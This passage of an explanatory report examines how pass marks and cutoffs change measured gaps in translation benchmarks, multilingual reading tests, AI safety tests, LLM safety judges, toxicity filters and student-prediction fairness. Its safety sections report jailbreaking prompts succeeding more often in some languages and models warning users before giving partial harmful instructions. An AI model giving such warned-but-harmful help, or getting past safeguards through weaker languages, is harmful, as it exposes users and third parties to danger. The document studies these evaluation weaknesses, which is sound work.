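| Medium | South Asia | Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi |
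| Low | Africa | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic |
| Low | South America | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani |

Another language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the returned text with the original. Both texts were in English, so the judge could not favour answers in one language over those in another, a bias that Zhou and colleagues found in the AI judges they studied.

The judge lists the errors and deducts points under a system called MQM, which translation researchers developed for human use:

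score = 100 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors).

Skorobogat and colleagues took their pass mark of 80 from earlier work on translation quality, where a lower score means that a person should review the translation. A major error changes the meaning, and a critical one destroys it or adds invented content. The pass mark is mainly a test for critical errors, because a text with just one scores 75 and fails, however good the rest is, while a text with four major errors scores exactly 80 and passes.

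The round trip is also a kind of all-or-nothing test, because a mistake in any of the five translations can ruin the result. Gemini-3-Flash passed 97.0% of the time on high-resource sequences and 59.2% on low-resource ones. If all five steps were equally hard and a text passed only when each went well, these rates would imply that each step succeeded 99.4% and 90.0% of the time, respectively. The steps probably differ in difficulty, however. Gemini-3-Flash passed 78.5% of the time on the African sequence and 40.0% on the South American one, where Quechua and Guarani probably caused most of the failures.

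### What the pass mark did to the gap

The appendix to the benchmark paper gives each model's average penalty score, with no cutoff. It also gives a direct score, which is the judge's rating from 0 to 100 of how much of the meaning survived. The table compares high- and low-resource sequences on all three measures. Unlike "Instruct" versions of a model, "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer.

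| Model | Pass rate, high and low | Gap | Penalty score, high and low | Gap | Direct score, high and low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 97.0% and 59.2% | 37.8 | 91.0 and 75.4 | 15.6 | 93.0 and 79.4 | 13.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B (Instruct) | 89.0% and 32.0% | 57.0 | 87.6 and 39.2 | 48.4 | 90.4 and 56.1 | 34.3 |
| GLM-5 (Thinking) | 89.8% and 18.8% | 71.0 | 88.5 and 26.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 and 54.1 | 36.4 |
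| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3% and 1.0% | 80.3 | 84.6 and −3.7 | 88.3 | 87.6 and 33.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-235B (Instruct) | 67.7% and 0.2% | 67.5 | 74.7 and −11.6 | 86.3 | 78.4 and 4.7 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-30B (Instruct) | 42.3% and 0.0% | 42.3 | 61.0 and −10.8 | 71.8 | 73.6 and 0.1 | 73.5 |

For Gemini-3-Flash and GLM-5 (Thinking), the gap in pass rates is wider than the gaps in direct scores and penalty scores. For Qwen3-235B (Instruct), it is narrower than both. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, it is wider than the gap in direct scores but narrower than the gap in penalty scores.

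The gap in pass rates was wider than the gap in penalty scores for eight of the 22 models and narrower for the other fourteen. The eight were exactly the models whose average penalty score on low-resource sequences was above zero; the average was below zero for the rest. The penalty score can keep falling after nearly every text has failed, when the pass rate has little room left to fall. Compared with the gap in direct scores, the gap in pass rates was wider for 17 models and narrower for five.

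These counts need some care because a percentage point of texts and a penalty point are different units. Comparing two models on one measure at a time avoids that problem. Qwen3-235B (Instruct) has a slightly smaller language gap than GLM-5 (Thinking) in pass rates, but its gap is 24 points larger in penalty scores and about twice as large in direct scores. A buyer who looked only at the gap in pass rates would judge Qwen3-235B (Instruct) the more even-handed model, even though it is almost useless in the low-resource sequences.

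The ranking of the models by ratio also depends on whether one compares passes or failures. Gemini-3-Flash passed 1.6 times as often on high-resource sequences as on low-resource ones, GLM-5 (Thinking) 4.8 times and Qwen3-235B (Instruct) about 270 times. But Gemini-3-Flash failed 14 times as often on the low-resource sequences as on the high-resource ones, GLM-5 (Thinking) 8 times and Qwen3-235B (Instruct) only 3 times, so the best model looks the most unequal when failures are compared. The ratio of 270 is also very unstable, because only one text out of 400 passed on the low-resource sequences.

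Scanlan recommends estimating the distance between two bell curves from the pass rates. This method gives gaps of 1.6 standard deviations for Gemini-3-Flash, 2.2 for GLM-5 (Thinking) and 3.3 for Qwen3-235B (Instruct), which puts the three models in the same order as the scores do. But penalties that come in increments of 25 are unlikely to follow a bell curve, and the Qwen3-235B figure depends on the same single text.

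### Differences below the pass mark

Ten of the 22 models passed less than 1.5% of the time on low-resource sequences. Their pass rates are nearly the same, but their direct scores range from 0.1 for Qwen3-30B (Instruct) to 36.0 for GLM-5 (Instruct). A translation that keeps a third of the meaning may still tell a reader what a letter is about, unlike one that keeps none. Pass rates this low hide that difference, and they would also hide much of a developer's progress in raising a model from the lowest of these scores to the highest.

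Pass rates near zero also make it hard to tell whether reasoning helps. On low-resource sequences, the Thinking version of Qwen3-235B passed 1.2% of the time and the Instruct version 0.2%. The Thinking version also did better on the direct score (14.2 against 4.7), but worse on the penalty score (−22.1 against −11.6).

That disagreement shows a weakness of the penalty score: it has no lower limit. A text with six critical errors scores −50 and one with ten scores −150, even if both are useless. A few such texts can pull down the average of a model that does acceptably on the rest. So a score with no pass mark applied is not automatically the better measure, and here the direct score is probably a better guide to how much meaning survived.

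When pass rates are close to zero, different measures can even show gaps in opposite directions. Nemotron-3-Nano, the weakest model, passed 0.8% of the time on medium-resource sequences and 3.0% on low-resource ones, and its penalty scores were also better on the low-resource ones. But its direct scores were better on medium-resource sequences, at 22.0 versus 8.3. This may be because the model sometimes left text untranslated, so that it came back intact. Older translation programs were known for this, though Skorobogat and colleagues say that modern ones are not prone to it.

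The pass mark can also enlarge a difference between sequences that a model handles fairly well. Gemma-4-31B (Instruct) averaged 88.2 penalty points on the South Asian sequence and 76.0 on the North European one, a difference of 12.2. These averages lie on either side of the pass mark of 80, and the pass rates were 90.0% and 61.5%, a gap of 28.5 percentage points.

### Stable rankings and unstable gaps

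Skorobogat and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the pass mark and found that the models' rankings were highly stable. The published averages support this, since the ranking by pass rate has a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by either of the other scores. This correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. There are exceptions, such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (Thinking), which is 12th by pass rate and 7th by penalty score.

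Ranking the models by the size of their gap between high- and low-resource sequences gives quite a different result. The gaps in pass rates have a correlation of 0.64 with the gaps in penalty scores, but only 0.22 with the gaps in direct scores. Qwen3-30B (Instruct) has the third-smallest gap by pass rate and the second-largest by direct score.

A change of measure leaves the order of the models mostly the same, because a better model tends to do better on every measure. It can still change the gap, which is the difference between two results for the same model, because it may affect those results differently. Skorobogat and colleagues are right that all 22 models perform sharply worse on low-resource sequences whatever the measure. But their check does not show that the size of the drop is stable across measures, or which model has the smallest drop.

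The benchmark's agreement with users' opinions has the same limit. Skorobogat and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. They tested six models on simpler round trips through one language at a time, using seven well-resourced languages such as French and Japanese. The correlation supports using the test to choose between models for those languages, but it is little evidence that a pass rate on the Guarani sequence reflects what Guarani speakers experience.

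### Small gaps in weak models

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) tests local knowledge in 31 languages. Native speakers wrote 500 questions in each language about topics familiar to its speakers, such as a singer little known outside Sweden. The test uses exact match, so an answer counts only if it matches one on an accepted list after some tidying of capitals and punctuation. Hupkes and Bogoychev report each model's average score and the gap between its best and worst languages.

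Hupkes and Bogoychev tested 11 models that are now old. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average, 34.4%, with a gap of 34.8 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B instruct had the lowest average, 2.5%, and by far the smallest gap, 8 points. Hupkes and Bogoychev observe that small gaps occur only in models that do badly overall and so have little room to fall, and they recommend reading the gap together with the average.

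The floor keeps the gap small only when a model does badly in every language, so a model with a low average can still have a large gap. Mixtral 8x22B-it averaged 10.1%, but its gap was 39.2 points, larger than Gemini's, so it must have scored at least 39.2% in its best language.

Chance also contributes substantially to the gap between the best and worst of 31 results, each based on 250 questions. If a model had a true score of 34.4% in every language, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points. With a true score of 2.5%, the gap would be about 4 points, half the gap that Qwen2.5 72B instruct showed.

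Harder questions also reduced the gap in points. Hupkes and Bogoychev held out a set of questions about less-visited Wikipedia pages, on which the average score across all models fell from 24% to 21% and the average gap fell from 37 points to 34. They suggest that harder material may hide differences between languages. But the gap grew slightly relative to the average score, from 1.5 times to 1.6 times.

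Exact match probably exaggerated these gaps only slightly, if at all. The researchers also tried three measures that give credit for partial matches and found no new patterns. This makes sense because the answers are short names, numbers and places. For a three-token answer, per-token accuracies of 99% and 97% give exact-match rates of 97.0% and 91.3%, a gap of about 6 points. For a 50-token answer, the same accuracies would give a gap of about 39 points.

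The format of answers can affect scores more than partial credit does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.8% on the English questions because it did not answer in a format the scoring program could read. Hupkes and Bogoychev left the model out of their analysis of how knowledge transfers between languages, but its gap of 47.6 points remains in the main results, and English may well be the low end of that gap. The languages also had different questions, so some of each gap comes from differences in the questions. Tagalog had the second-highest average of all 31 languages, probably because its questions were easier.

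### Partial credit and a gap that remains

The August 2026 study by da Silva and Eicher avoids both problems. Five recent models read the same 150 articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages, in professional human translations. The questions and answers were always in English. Only the language of the article changed, so the result could not be affected by answers splitting into more tokens in some languages than in others.

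For open questions, they used a score called Token-F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the reference is "lack of clean drinking water" and the model writes "lack of clean water", precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Under exact match, the answer would score 0.

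On questions that required inference or an understanding of the whole article, the models still had an average F1 of 0.456 when they read English and 0.078 lower (about 17%) when they read the 16 other languages, with a 95% range of 0.072 to 0.084 for the difference. Da Silva and Eicher report that the gap also appears under other scoring methods. All-or-nothing scoring therefore can't be the whole reason for differences between languages.

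People compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read. They preferred the answer based on the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the 138 cases where they chose one. Their ratings of single answers were less helpful, because different people often rated the same answer quite differently.

Most of the gap between English and the other languages is present even in Portuguese, which scored 0.061 below English. The other 16 languages averaged only 0.016 below Portuguese, and one of them, Swahili, scored above it. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score in English, 0.489, and also the largest gap, 0.101.

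The gap depended on the kind of question. It was 0.242 when the answer was stated in the text, 0.044 when the models had to interpret the author's purpose, and 0.024 on the simplest questions, which had fixed answers marked right or wrong. So right-or-wrong marking doesn't always produce a large gap, particularly when the questions are easy or a guess has a fair chance of being right.

Models can earn partial credit without reading the article. When da Silva and Eicher gave four of the models 36 of the questions with no article, the average F1 was still 0.285, because the models could often guess or already knew something about the subject. Reading the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.006 in Fon, a West African language. The score for Fon was thus about a third lower than for English, but the benefit of reading was 96% smaller. The sample is small, and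 the researchers call this analysis exploratory. Still, a 17% reduction in F1 probably understates how much less the models understood, since much of the remaining score did not depend on reading the article.

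## Safety tests and content filters across languages and dialects

A safety test gives a language model harmful requests and checks whether its answers help with the harm. A content filter is a separate program that screens posts, requests or answers and flags those it rates as abusive or dangerous. Both usually start with a score and then apply a cutoff. In both, cases that score above the cutoff are judged harmful, so a false positive is a harmless case wrongly judged harmful.

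### From a harm score to a count of unsafe answers

Most large safety tests use a second language model as the judge. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which compares English with Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, gives its judge a set of rules, the request and the answer, and asks for a score on a five-point scale. To turn these scores into a share of unsafe answers, someone has to choose the lowest score that counts as unsafe. The table shows an invented example with 100 answers in each of two languages, where a score of 1 means the answer is harmless and 5 means it gives all the help requested.

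| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average | Unsafe if 3 or more | Unsafe if 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 10% | 6% |
| Second language | 75 | 5 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 1.52 | 20% | 5% |

With a cutoff of 3, the model's measured rate of unsafe answers is twice as high in the second language as in English, but with a cutoff of 4 it is slightly lower. The difference comes from the 15 answers with middle scores, which might warn the user but still give part of the help.

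Real models often give such answers, and testers grade them differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the grading of one test as deliberately conservative. Many answers counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included some procedural detail. A more lenient grader would have passed some of them, which would have raised the pass rate most in whichever language had the most such answers.

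Some tests also apply cutoffs to a model's overall share of violating answers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models in English by comparing this share with that of a reference system. A model earns "Good" if its share is up to 1.5 times the reference share, "Fair" if it is above that, and "Poor" if it is more than 3 times the reference share. Using this scale in other languages could hide differences in safety between them. If the reference system gave violating answers twice as often in Hindi as in English, a model with the same rates would earn "Good" in both languages.

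### The joint test in ten languages

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran a joint safety test in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

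The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (trying to make a model ignore its rules). The testers gave them to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which they call A and B in the results without revealing which is which. Both models date from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current systems. An automatic judge and human annotators marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and the published rate is based on the human verdicts.

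On average, 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. The rate was slightly lower in most languages than in English, and in every language it was within about 10 to 15% of the English rate. A gap of that size can still mean many more unacceptable answers. If 92% of answers were acceptable in English and 80% in another language, the unacceptable share would be 8% in English and 20% in the other language, or 2.5 times as high.

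The gap also depended on the kind of harm. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. English scored about 8 percentage points below the best language for model A and about 14 below for model B.

The annotators did not record degrees of harm, so nobody can tell whether a graded score would widen or narrow the gap between these languages. The answers that Vij and colleagues describe suggest that the gap could change. In Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave partial or suggestive instructions, so the rate in those languages depends heavily on how annotators treat a warning.

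Annotators did not all treat warnings the same way. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure because it carried a warning and the guidelines allowed that, though the annotator found the rule questionable. Another evaluator rejected an answer about testing the DNA in someone else's hair despite its warnings, because the tone and detail seemed to encourage it. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one, so a difference between two languages may partly reflect a difference between two people's cutoffs. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves less than a fifth with other causes.

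The prompts also differed between languages. The Cantonese and Farsi sets left out jailbreaking, the hardest category, and included intellectual property, one of the easiest. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, so its safety rate for Cantonese partly measures the safety of its English answers. Model B answered 35% of the Farsi prompts in English.

A model can also pass a safety test because it misinterprets the prompt. The French testers describe a prompt meant to make the model break an instruction. The model misinterpreted the question and gave a useless reply, which counted as acceptable. If this happens more often in languages a model handles poorly, it narrows the measured safety gap between languages, and that measured gap could widen as the model improves.

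### How a judge's errors change the gap

Human annotation is expensive, so many tests rely on the automatic judge alone. Let p be the true share of unsafe answers, s the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly calls unsafe. Then

reported unsafe rate = p × s + (1 − p) × f.

Suppose that exactly 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in each of three languages.

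| | Unsafe answers caught (s) | Safe answers called unsafe (f) | Agreement with humans | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 1% | 98.6% | 10.4% |
| Second language | 60% | 1% | 95.1% | 6.9% |
| Third language | 95% | 5% | 95.0% | 14.0% |

The judge agrees with humans equally often in the second and third languages, but compared with English, it makes the model look safer in one and more dangerous in the other. As with exam marks, errors around the cutoff create a gap between groups that don't differ. Testers therefore need separate rates for the two kinds of error in each language, not just an agreement rate. They can then correct the result using p = (reported rate − f)/(s − f). For the second language, this gives (6.9 − 1)/(60 − 1), or 10%.

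In the joint test, the judge's verdicts differed from human verdicts by more than 5% in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The Japanese figure is larger than the whole range of differences between English and the other languages. If the testers had relied on the judge, its errors could have hidden the gap between languages or created a false one.

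These figures may overstate the disagreement about safety. The French testers report 97% agreement on whether answers were acceptable and, on most prompts, 8% disagreement about whether an answer was a refusal. The headline figure of 8.3% for French therefore probably includes disagreements about refusals. The judge also missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" is impolite.

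The judge's more serious errors were mostly unsafe answers that it accepted. The most common cause of disagreement was an answer that began with a warning and then shared harmful content, which the judge often accepted. Out of 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers, 21 were acceptable in English but not in Farsi, and 6 were equally unacceptable in both, for a total of about 27 unsafe Farsi answers. Most of the 21 were safe overall but included an unsafe detail, and the judge accepted all of those. Overall agreement in Farsi was therefore high even though the judge missed at least 11 of the roughly 27 unsafe answers, or 40%, since these were only 2% of all the Farsi answers.

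Measuring this error precisely takes many human verdicts. If 5% of answers are unsafe and a judge catches 60% of them, people would need to check about 1,800 randomly chosen answers in each language to estimate that 60% to within 10 percentage points.

### Two judges and the same answers

Comparing two judges takes less work. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same 3,150 answers as safe, unsafe or invalid. The answers came from Llama 3 8B, a small, older model, with 315 in each of ten languages. The table gives unsafe rates for three of the languages, calculated from the published counts.

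| | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gap with English, GPT-4o | Gap with English, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.9% | 2.5% | | |
| Korean | 10.8% | 15.6% | 8.0 points | 13.0 points |
| Swahili, all answers | 41.5% | 42.2% | 38.6 points | 39.7 points |
| Swahili, without invalid answers | 59.4% | 54.5% | 56.6 points | 52.0 points |

The judges' overall unsafe counts differ by only 1.93% of the answers, so the paper calls the differences between them minor, but the difference varies by language. The judges nearly agree in English, while in Korean their unsafe rates are almost 5 points apart, so the gap between Korean and English is 8 points with one judge and 13 with the other.

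In Swahili, the choice of judge matters less than the treatment of invalid answers, which were presumably incoherent or irrelevant. GPT-4o labeled 94 Swahili answers invalid, while English had none. Excluding them raises the gap by 18 points under GPT-4o's labels. Either choice is reasonable, since including them measures how often a Swahili speaker receives something dangerous, and excluding them measures how well the safeguards work when the model produces a usable reply.

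The two judges may also share mistakes. People checked 300 answers from three fine-tuned versions of the model and found 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o found 150. GPT-4o was stricter than the people in this test, the opposite of the usual error in the joint test. The totals don't show how many individual verdicts differed, because false positives and false negatives cancel out. Also, 30 answers per language are too few to compare languages.

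### How widely judges differ between languages

Some recent evidence is more favourable to automatic judges. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models that take both images and text, compared two judges with human evaluators in ten languages. On average, GPT-5 agreed with the humans 93.41% of the time and Qwen-Guard 92.63%, and agreement was high in every language. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), where judges decided whether a model had agreed to write misinformation, agreement usually exceeded 85% but was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. These results don't contradict the joint test, because deciding whether a model complied is probably easier than deciding whether a half-helpful answer is dangerous.

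Many studies that use an LLM as a judge never check the judge separately in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews how researchers justify using these judges. One Arabic study relied on an English test in which GPT-4 agreed with people about 85% of the time, and compared none of its own Arabic verdicts with a human's. Another study reported a correlation of 0.948 with expert grades, pooled over two languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) checked its judge in all 12 of its South Asian languages, with a bilingual audit of 5% of the answers. It reports a moderate kappa of about 0.64 across languages and categories, but a pooled figure can't show whether the judge is harsher in one language than in another.

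*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared safety judges in four languages and found that the best judge in one language was not always the best in another. A model's score on a multilingual knowledge test did not predict how well it judged safety in the same language.

The languages that cause the most errors are also hard to predict. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (November 2026) tested judges of general answer quality, including GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 was right 69.0% of the time in Bengali, 73.0% in Arabic and 92.9% in Egyptian Arabic written in Latin letters, though one might have expected the last to be the hardest.

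### Filters and African American English

A content filter typically estimates the probability that a text is toxic and flags the text if that probability exceeds a cutoff. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) gives an example from toxic-bert, a widely used filter. A sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman scored 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man scored 0.90. A cutoff of 0.70 flags only the second sentence, while a cutoff of 0.50 flags both and a cutoff of 0.95 flags neither, even though the gap between the scores is the same in each case.

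Content filters can treat dialects unequally. In 2019, Sap and colleagues examined several large datasets used to train hate-speech detectors. As Ghimire recounts, all of them linked features of African American English with toxicity, and models trained on them treated the dialect as a sign of abuse even in harmless posts.

Ghimire tested the toxicity filter toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard American English. The average scores for "identity hate" were 0.046 and 0.005, almost nine times as high for African American English. When he varied the cutoff from 0 to 1, the filter flagged more of the African American English tweets at every cutoff except 0 and 1.

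The average scores also show how large that gap is across cutoffs, because the average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the flag rate averaged over all cutoffs. By this measure, the filter flags 27.9% of the African American English tweets and 14.8% of the others, a gap of 13 percentage points. The gap at any particular cutoff may be larger or smaller. The median score for African American English was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets accounts for most of the average.

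Ghimire treats every flag as a false positive because he assumes all 20,000 tweets were harmless, which he admits is unlikely. A language model also sorted the tweets by dialect, and the two sets differ in subject as well as grammar. If one set contains more swearing or arguments, part of the gap is not due to dialect. The filter is old, and its developers recommend a successor that Ghimire did not test.

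*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score answers during the training of other models, on pairs of texts with the same meaning in African American English and mainstream English. The reward models matched human preferences about 4% less often for African American English than for mainstream English, and they frequently gave the African American English text the lower score. The study tested preferences rather than toxicity, but differences in subject can't explain the gap because the paired texts had the same meaning.

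Ghimire's chart supports the claim that no single cutoff gives the two dialects equal flag rates, which is narrower than his conclusion that no cutoff is fair. The choice of cutoff still matters, because a high one flags fewer harmless posts in both dialects but lets more abuse through. His data contain no posts labelled as abusive, so they can't be used to measure how much more.

### Filters in other languages

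*SingGuard* (2026) finds that moderation models often make the opposite error in languages other than English, failing to flag unsafe requests. It scores their flags by F1, the combination of precision and recall also used in the reading tests. Qwen3Guard-8B, at its "loose" setting, scored 0.84 on a set of translated prompts but 0.52 on a harder set of real toxic prompts in many languages. Another filter, WildGuard, scored 0.77 and 0.55. These scores show that filters are unreliable on real multilingual text, but they pool languages, so they don't show which speakers are most affected. The two sets also differ in more than language, so language may not explain the whole drop.

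Moving a shared cutoff reduces one of these errors but increases the other. Lowering it would catch more dangerous requests in poorly covered languages, but it would also flag more harmless posts in African American English. A company could set a separate cutoff for each language, though identifying a dialect from a short post is much harder than telling Swahili from English. As with face matching, no cutoff can fix a filter that is less accurate in one language than in another.

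A filter that flags nothing has a false positive rate of zero, so a low rate does not prove that a filter is good. For this reason, *BabelSafe* (2026), which compares 11 multilingual filters, highlights good false positive rates only among filters that catch at least half of the unsafe texts. A filter might meet this cutoff in one language but not in another.

Outsiders need the underlying scores to see how the gap between languages changes with the cutoff, but they often can't get them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) notes that many commercial filters, including those from Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock, return a verdict with no score. Only the developers of those filters can test other cutoffs or change the one in use.

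Developers sometimes adjust their filters after release. In August 2026, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). When these safeguards fire, a less capable model takes over the conversation. The announcement doesn't report the effect by language. If a developer achieved such a reduction by raising a cutoff, the gap in false positive rates between two languages would probably shrink in percentage points but grow as a ratio, as it did in the test of the police face-matching software.

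### One threshold for a whole model

The largest AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which commit them to stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. These thresholds classify models rather than people, so there is no gap in pass rates between groups. The risk is that a developer tests mainly in English and assumes the result holds in every language.

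Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, and it bases part of its answer on tests with numerical cutoffs. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with fewer safeguards, scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where a score above 0.80 counts as notable. On another virology test it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic does not give the test language with these results.

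The score of 0.81 is so close to the cutoff that a slightly different test could have reversed the result. That result mattered little, because Anthropic combines such scores with expert judgment and had already decided to treat earlier, weaker models as having this capability.

For capabilities, testing in English is usually the cautious choice, since models tend to know most in English. A model that falls short of a dangerous level in English is unlikely to reach it in Yoruba. The gap between languages has also shrunk quickly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives its models' results on a general-knowledge test as a percentage of their English scores. For Yoruba, the figures ranged from 46.1% to 78.9%, depending on the model, in a version from October 2025, and from 87.0% to 98.5% by June 2026. A dangerous skill found in English is therefore increasingly likely to be available in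 other languages.

The joint test found that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker in languages other than English, so English-only tests will tend to overstate their strength. A framework's conclusion usually depends on both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, treats Mythos 5.1 as possibly past the weapons threshold but still rates the risk as low because it judges that filters and other protections work. That conclusion has to hold in every language the model understands, which an average across languages can't establish.

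The same system card averages its results on harmful requests across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Overall, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's answers were harmless without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, and 99.53% were harmless with them. If each language had the same number of prompts, the first figure could mean 5.3% harmful answers in every language, or 4% in six languages and 13% in the seventh. According to *Section 8*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model's results differed very little between the same seven languages. That makes a large gap less likely for its successor, Fable 5.1, but doesn't rule one out.

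A bigger limitation is that the test of harmful requests does not cover dozens of languages in which Fable 5.1 can answer well. Anthropic tests the model's general knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, and reports an average accuracy of 94.0%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Much of this work is reading and writing code, so the test language probably has little effect on the capability. It matters more for the protections, which have to recognise a harmful request however the user phrases it. OpenAI organises its main results on harmful requests by the kind of harm.

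OpenAI's earlier *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes models that classify content according to a written safety policy, but it tests them across languages only indirectly. OpenAI gave them a general-knowledge test in 14 languages and found that they did as well as the models they were built from. A model must know a language to judge safety in it, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* found that knowledge scores did not predict judging ability. That comparison left out specialised safety models, so it may not apply to OpenAI's. A direct test would have the models classify the same harmful and harmless texts in all 14 languages, and would report how often they missed harmful texts and flagged harmless ones in each language.

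## Measuring a gap without choosing one cutoff

Schools can use software to predict which students will fail an exam, so that teachers can help them in time. In *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems*, Le Quy, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked how equally such software treats women and men. Their answer depended on the exam's pass mark and on how they measured the gap.

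### Moving the pass mark from 4 to 16

One of their five datasets covers 649 students at two Portuguese schools, with final grades out of 20 and a usual pass mark of 10. They trained six models on 70% of the students and tested them on the other 195. They then varied the pass mark from 4 to 16 and tracked seven measures for one model, a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes/no questions.

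| Measure | What it compares between women and men | Gap as the pass mark rose |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share predicted to pass | Tended to grow |
| Equal opportunity | Share predicted to pass, among those who passed | Tended to grow |
| Predictive parity | Share who passed, among those predicted to pass | Tended to grow |
| Predictive equality | Share predicted to pass, among those who failed | Tended to shrink |
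| Equalised odds | Sum of the equal opportunity and predictive equality gaps | Tended to shrink |
| ABROCA | Area between the groups' ROC curves (explained below) | Tended to shrink |
| Treatment equality | Wrong predictions of failure per wrong prediction of a pass | Neither pattern |

Raising the pass mark changes which students count as having passed, so the software has a different task at each mark. This is separate from changing the minimum predicted chance at which the software predicts a pass.

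Small numbers may explain much of the pattern. At the usual pass mark of 10, the published rates imply that only 12 women and 14 men in the test group failed. The decision tree wrongly predicted a pass for 2 of those women and 4 of those men, a gap of 12 percentage points. One more wrong prediction for a woman would have cut the gap to less than 4 points. As the pass mark rises, more students fail and fewer pass, so chance has less effect on the gap among those who failed and more on the gap among those who passed. Chance tends to enlarge a gap measured as an absolute difference, so the gap would tend to shrink among students who failed and grow among those who passed even if the software treated both sexes alike.

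The measures also ranked the models differently at a single pass mark. At 10, a support vector machine had the smallest ABROCA of the six models but the largest gap in error rates between men and women who failed. It wrongly predicted a pass for 9 of the 14 men and 4 of the 12 women.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) varied the cutoff that FaceNet, a face-recognition model, used to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. As the cutoff rose, the largest difference between groups in false positives fell towards zero, while the largest difference in false negatives rose. The police algorithm showed a similar trade-off.

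The study grouped people by the first letter of their names, so it can't show how the software treats different populations. Its published accuracy of 90% for one group is also hard to reconcile with that group's false positive rate of 5% and false negative rate of 3%, which imply an accuracy between 95% and 97%.

Alsayed also proposes an index of how much fairness measures disagree and reports values of about 1 or more, described as substantial disagreement. But in the study's example, the four groups rank in the same order from best to worst on accuracy and both error rates. The index for that example is 0.91 with accuracy unchanged, and 0.02 with accuracy reversed so that high values are bad, as they are for error rates. The published formula doesn't include this reversal, so the index may largely reflect the direction of the scales.

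### Eight students and every possible cutoff

An invented example shows what each alternative to a single cutoff measures. Software scores eight students from 0 to 1 on their chance of finishing a course. The college lets all eight take the course and sees who finishes.

| | Lowest score | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.3, dropped out | 0.5, finished | 0.6, dropped out | 0.9, finished |
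| Group B | 0.1, dropped out | 0.3, finished | 0.4, dropped out | 0.7, finished |

The groups did equally well, but every student in group B scored 0.2 lower than the corresponding student in group A. If the college later admits only students above a cutoff, the gap between the groups depends on the cutoff.

| Cutoff | Group A admitted | Group B admitted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
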